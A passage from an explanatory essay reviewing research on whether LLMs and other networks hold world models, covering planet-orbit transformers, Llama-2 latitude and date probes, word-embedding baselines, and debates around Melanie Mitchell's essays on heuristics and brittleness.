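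The Manhattan results also don't show that the networks use heuristics. Apart from the probe, the tests measure only a network's predictions, and a badly distorted map could produce the same failures. The study's LLM results have the same limitation. GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle with three people but passed a version of the consistency test only 21% of the time.

### From Kepler to Newton

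Vafa and others later ran a physics test that bears directly on Mitchell's comparison with Ptolemy. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they trained a transformer to predict the positions of orbiting planets. Kepler described such orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with general laws of motion. Under those laws, how the planets move next depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, but when the researchers tested whether it extrapolated from these quantities, it showed little tendency to do so.

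Even a purpose-built world model can have this problem. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents designed to predict the effects of their own actions. Some did well on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps.

The orbit result may have come more from how the researchers set up the network than from transformers in general. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Each token was represented by random numbers at the start of training, so neighboring positions were initially no more alike than distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of position from the tokens had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravity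 depends on distance, which the network could hardly compute from such inaccurate positions.

Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that it would learn to cope with its own small errors. The network then learned a coherent model, but it was Kepler's model, which meant fitting an ellipse to all the past positions and continuing the curve.

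To get Newton's model, they cut off the network's view of the more distant past. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)/|**r**(*t*)|³ × (Δ*t*)²

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the Sun and *GM* sets the strength of the Sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the Sun's pull. Only the two latest positions appear on the right, so a network that computes the force doesn't need the rest of the orbit. When Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the immediate past, it stopped fitting curves and developed internal representations of the force.

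This is some of the best support for a conjecture that Mitchell makes near the end of her essay. She thinks people probably use heuristics too, but can't learn nearly as many specific rules as an LLM can. She guesses that limits on our working memory, speed and energy, together with a complex and changing environment, force us to form more abstract models. Machines may need similar constraints and challenges to do the same.

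The Manhattan results fit the part about challenges, since random routes produced the most coherent network, but that network also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. The orbit experiment is better evidence for the part about constraints, because a shorter memory moved the network from curve-fitting toward computing forces. But Liu and colleagues chose a memory limit that suited the physics, and the same limit would severely impair Othello-GPT, because nobody can work out the board from the last two moves.

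## Do language models trained on text have models of the real world?

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello moves, so it may be a poor guide to LLMs, which are trained on text. An Othello board can be described completely by listing what is on each of its 64 squares. The real world has no complete description, and text covers only parts of it, sometimes wrongly. Researchers have therefore looked in LLMs for models of small parts of the world, such as where places are and when people lived.

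In her one sentence on this work, Mitchell writes that the claimed world models closest to maps on Andreas's scale are layouts of places and times that form because certain words occur together, as in older word embeddings and in models trained on place names.

### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and saved the activations for the last token of each name. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested the probes on places they hadn't been trained on. They did the same with the names of 37,539 historical figures, predicting the year each one died.

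In the largest Llama-2 model (70 billion parameters), R² was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for historical figures. Nonlinear probes hardly improved these scores. R² was only 0.36 for places within New York City, such as schools, churches and bridges. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a low score there because most of these places are obscure.

They also considered that the LLM might represent only which country each place is in, and that the probe might learn where the countries are from its own training. To test this, they left all of one country's places out of a probe's training data and then tested the probe on those places. For each place, they measured the percentage of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give 50%. The average was 7% when the probes had trained on other places in the same country and 16%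 when they hadn't.

The probes usually put a missing country in roughly the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the LLM itself had learned some geography, because labels for larger or overlapping regions could have the same effect. When they left out a whole New York borough, the figure was 43%, close to chance.

They also had some evidence that the model uses this information. They found a neuron in the smallest Llama-2 that tracks dates, fixed it at different values, and had the model complete sentences about when a famous song, film and book were written. Changing the neuron's value could change the predicted decade for all three. This is the same kind of evidence as the Othello interventions provide, but there is much less of it, and it concerns dates rather than places.

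### Cities in the Atlantic

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected while Gurnee and Tegmark's paper was spreading on X. He had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, because correlating with location is not the same as representing it. Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, so a system that tracks which words occur together will place them near each other. Researchers had extracted rough geography from text this way as early as 2009. Marcus also pointed out that the paper's map had dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

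His colleague Ernest Davis proposed testing this by asking the LLM for the distance between a city that the probe wrongly puts in the ocean and one that it places correctly. If the answer doesn't reflect the wrong position, Davis argued, the LLM isn't using the probe's map.

The test is useful because it examines how the LLM uses the information. But a correct answer might only show that the probe was wrong. A probe has to fit tens of thousands of places with one weighted sum for each coordinate, so it may misplace a city that the LLM locates well. Davis also complained that the model treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees and doesn't represent the fact that the ends meet. But Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict longitude on that scale, so this tells us little about the LLM.

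### A map made of country labels

Suppose an LLM knew which country each place was in and nothing else about its location. One activation might be 1 for every French place and 0 for all others, another might do the same for Kenya, and so on. A linear probe could then predict latitude as

latitude = *w*₁ × France + *w*₂ × Kenya + …

Training would set the probe's weight for each country to roughly the average latitude of the places there. The probe would put Lille and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France, although they are more than 800 km apart. The LLM would have no map, because the geography would be in the probe's weights, which come from the true coordinates used to train the probe.

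Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well such a method would do if it got every country right. R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes. The reason lies in the definition:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the overall average)

Places are spread over the whole globe, so the denominator in R² is large and errors of a few degrees within a country barely affect the score. Barenholtz raised the R² for latitude of Llama-2-7B, the smallest version, from 0.88 to 0.93 by replacing each prediction with the average prediction for the place's country, even though this discards differences within countries. Dates have the same problem. The historical figures died over a span of nearly 2,800 years, so knowing only the right century gives an R² of almost exactly 1.

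### How much can word statistics explain?

Barenholtz then tested how much of the result he could reproduce without an LLM, using static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from which words occur together in text. He represented each place by averaging the lists for the words in its name, and trained linear probes on the averages. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the embeddings.

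Part of the signal comes from regional vocabulary. Names of places farther east had embeddings more like those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther south had embeddings closer to those of "dengue" and "mozambican".

Word averages can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also used static entity vectors. These give each Wikipedia article its own fixed list of numbers, based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with. The table compares them with two LLMs, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Pythia-2.8B, on the places that have an entity vector. The last column shows how well the predictions match the true order of places within a country, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

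| Source of the prediction | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

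The entity vectors match Pythia on R² and come fairly close to Llama-2, but their median error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so two methods can have similar R² values even when one places a typical city much less accurately.

Barenholtz stresses that all four methods are weak within countries, where a real map should help. But these probes were trained to reduce errors across the whole world, and getting the order within a country right does little to reduce those errors. When he removed everything that a linear method could predict from a place's country and trained a new probe on what was left of Llama-2's activations, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. When he also removed what the static word embeddings could predict, they fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains more local geography than the main scores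 suggest, and static word embeddings account for only part of it.

In a harder test, Barenholtz left an entire continent out of the probes' training. For every method, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing the average location of all the places tested.

He argues that researchers can't use a probe's accuracy to distinguish a model of the world from associations between words, so they should report static embeddings as a baseline. He doesn't conclude that LLMs lack world models. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for a baseline. It puts presidential speeches in order of date, but speeches from the same years share topics and vocabulary, so the order alone doesn't show that a model has a timeline.

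Barenholtz also lists several limits of the comparison. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage because they come with each place already identified and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. The largest LLM he tested had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may have more detailed maps. The baseline also doesn't address interventions, such as those on Othello-GPT.

### Was the map already in the text?

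Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who all worked on the first Othello-GPT study, have since proposed a stricter definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They start with a simple function, such as a linear probe, that extracts some feature of the world from a network's activations. They call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract the same feature directly from the network's input, since otherwise the network may just be passing the feature along.

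They single out Gurnee and Tegmark's maps as a case that needs more work, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map. However, an LLM's input is a name, not a table of such counts. The letters of "Lyon" don't show where the city is, so the LLM must have learned its location during training.

Whether the map is "learned" therefore depends on what counts as the input. If the input is just the place name, Llama-2 seems to have learned the map. Probes on the average of a name's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, had an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both in a later layer. If the input includes all the text the LLM trained on, that text already contained a rough map, and the LLM made it more accurate.

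Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how the map gets into the text. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ how often each occurs at all. The strength of their association is roughly

log(*P*ᵢⱼ / (*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

For the names of months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. March and April are about as strongly associated as September and October. Word embeddings compress a huge table of such associations into a short list of numbers for each word. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the associations depend only on distance around a cycle, the best compression consists of waves. Month *m* gets the numbers

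*a*₁cos(2π*m*/12), *a*₁sin(2π*m*/12), *a*₂cos(4π*m*/12), *a*₂sin(4π*m*/12), …

The first two numbers for each month place the months in order around a circle, and later numbers add finer detail. Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. On a map, the strongest waves change slowly from one side to the other. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate latitude or longitude, which is why a linear probe can recover them. The researchers found the predicted shapes in LLMs and in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

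The circle remained even when they deleted every direct association between two months, because the months' associations with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to recover the order. So the embeddings reflect the time of year, a hidden variable that affects many words at once, rather than just which months appear together.

Barenholtz's results make the contrast between word statistics and world models less sharp than Marcus suggests. People tend to mention nearby places together, so word statistics contain information about where places are, and compressing those statistics recovers some of the map. Mitchell already counts simple word embeddings as map-like, so the results fit her view fairly well. They give little support to the stronger claim that LLMs have causal models of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that the maps they found are part of such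 a model.

Strictly speaking, the theory covers only word embeddings, while LLMs can also adjust a word's representation to its context. There is some evidence that LLMs use such shapes, which is what Davis wanted to see. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which LLMs use wave-like representations to do addition and curved ones to decide where to break a line of text.

### How people have responded to the essay

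Mitchell's essay appears to have no detailed published rebuttal, and most reader comments are sympathetic. One reader thought it obvious that words alone can't provide anything close to a complete world model. Another compared the embeddings of three sentences: "Skinny weighed 297 pounds", "Edward weighed 297 pounds" and "Skinny weighed 297 pounds of potatoes". The embeddings of the two sentences starting with "Skinny" were closest, although the two sentences about a person's weight are closer in meaning. The reader acknowledged that one example doesn't prove anything.

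A third reader compared people to birds, which use power efficiently, and machines to airplanes, which have so much power that efficiency hardly matters. If the comparison holds, an LLM that can store a vast number of rules might never need the compact models that Mitchell thinks people form because of their limitations.

In September 2025, Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reached much the same conclusion as Mitchell, that today's generative AI appears to learn "bags of heuristics". It has the same gap as her essay, because its main examples, Othello and the Manhattan route-planning study, involve networks trained on a single task rather than LLMs.

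The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein are more favorable to LLMs in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), though they are answering skeptics in general rather than Mitchell. They draw five conditions from theories of mental representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect behavior, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a selection process such as training. They argue that LLMs meet all five, and that appeals to memorization and shallow shortcuts don't refute this. They leave open whether LLMs have stable enough goals to count as having beliefs and desires.

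Most of this is compatible with Mitchell's essay. She accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board. A state can also meet most of these conditions without being abstract or easy to use. For example, a narrow rule about four squares carries information, affects behavior and results from training. The disagreement is over whether LLMs reason with their representations in a general way.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take a middle position. They distinguish between having a concept, tracking facts about the world, and finding a compact principle that connects many facts. As an example of the first, they cite a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the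 model claimed to be the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz's evidence for principles includes "grokking", in which a network that has seemed only to memorize its training data suddenly begins to do well on new data. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that a network can replace many special cases with something simpler, as Mitchell would want. But Beckmann and Queloz expect such mechanisms to exist alongside cruder ones in the same model, so they recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task. This seems more useful than asking whether LLMs in general have world models, especially because Mitchell thinks people use a mixture of mechanisms too.

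Mitchell hasn't changed her mind much. In March 2026 she told the writer Benjamin Riley that making sense of new situations requires a world model or a collection of them, and that she didn't think LLMs had that capacity yet (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*).

In "Jagged Intelligence", a June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that LLMs' strange errors and failures to generalize show that, if they have world models at all, "those internal models are not like ours". This argument leaves more room for world models of an unfamiliar kind than her 2025 essay did. The new essay relies on how LLMs behave, whereas the 2025 essay relied mostly on what researchers had found inside networks.

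One of her examples is a study by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant details to simple math problems. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but adding such details substantially lowered the models' scores.

### Are LLMs still brittle?

In February 2025, Mitchell wrote that LLMs "still exhibit brittleness", possibly because they rely on a very large bag of heuristics. She later noted in "Jagged Intelligence" that AI systems had earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology.

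Mitchell argues that high test scores can mislead. The questions, or very similar ones, may have been in a system's training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, but much worse on later ones. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a system can handle small changes to a question, which the Apple researchers tested.

Mitchell's examples are good reasons to test LLMs for robustness, but they can't show how brittle the newest ones are, because GPT-4 is an old model and the Apple result she describes is from 2025.

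Consistency tests also need careful interpretation, because requiring consistency lowers the score of any system that makes occasional random mistakes, whether or not it relies on brittle rules. A model with an independent 2% chance of error on each try would get five versions of a question all right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), even if the wording had no effect on its answers.

A system can be robust without having a world model, because it can pass demanding tests using local rules, as seems to happen in Othello. An LLM might do well on unfamiliar puzzles because it builds a model of each one, or because it has learned enough narrower strategies to cover most of them.

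Barenholtz suggests tests in which the facts conflict with the usual associations of the words. For example, researchers might give a model a story that moves Marseille to the coast of Norway, then ask about the city's winters, its neighbors and the ferry to Scotland. A model that relied on the usual associations of "Marseille" would tend to describe a Mediterranean city. Even if all the answers were correct, researchers would need to look inside the network, ideally with interventions, to tell whether it had moved the city on an internal map or worked out each answer separately.
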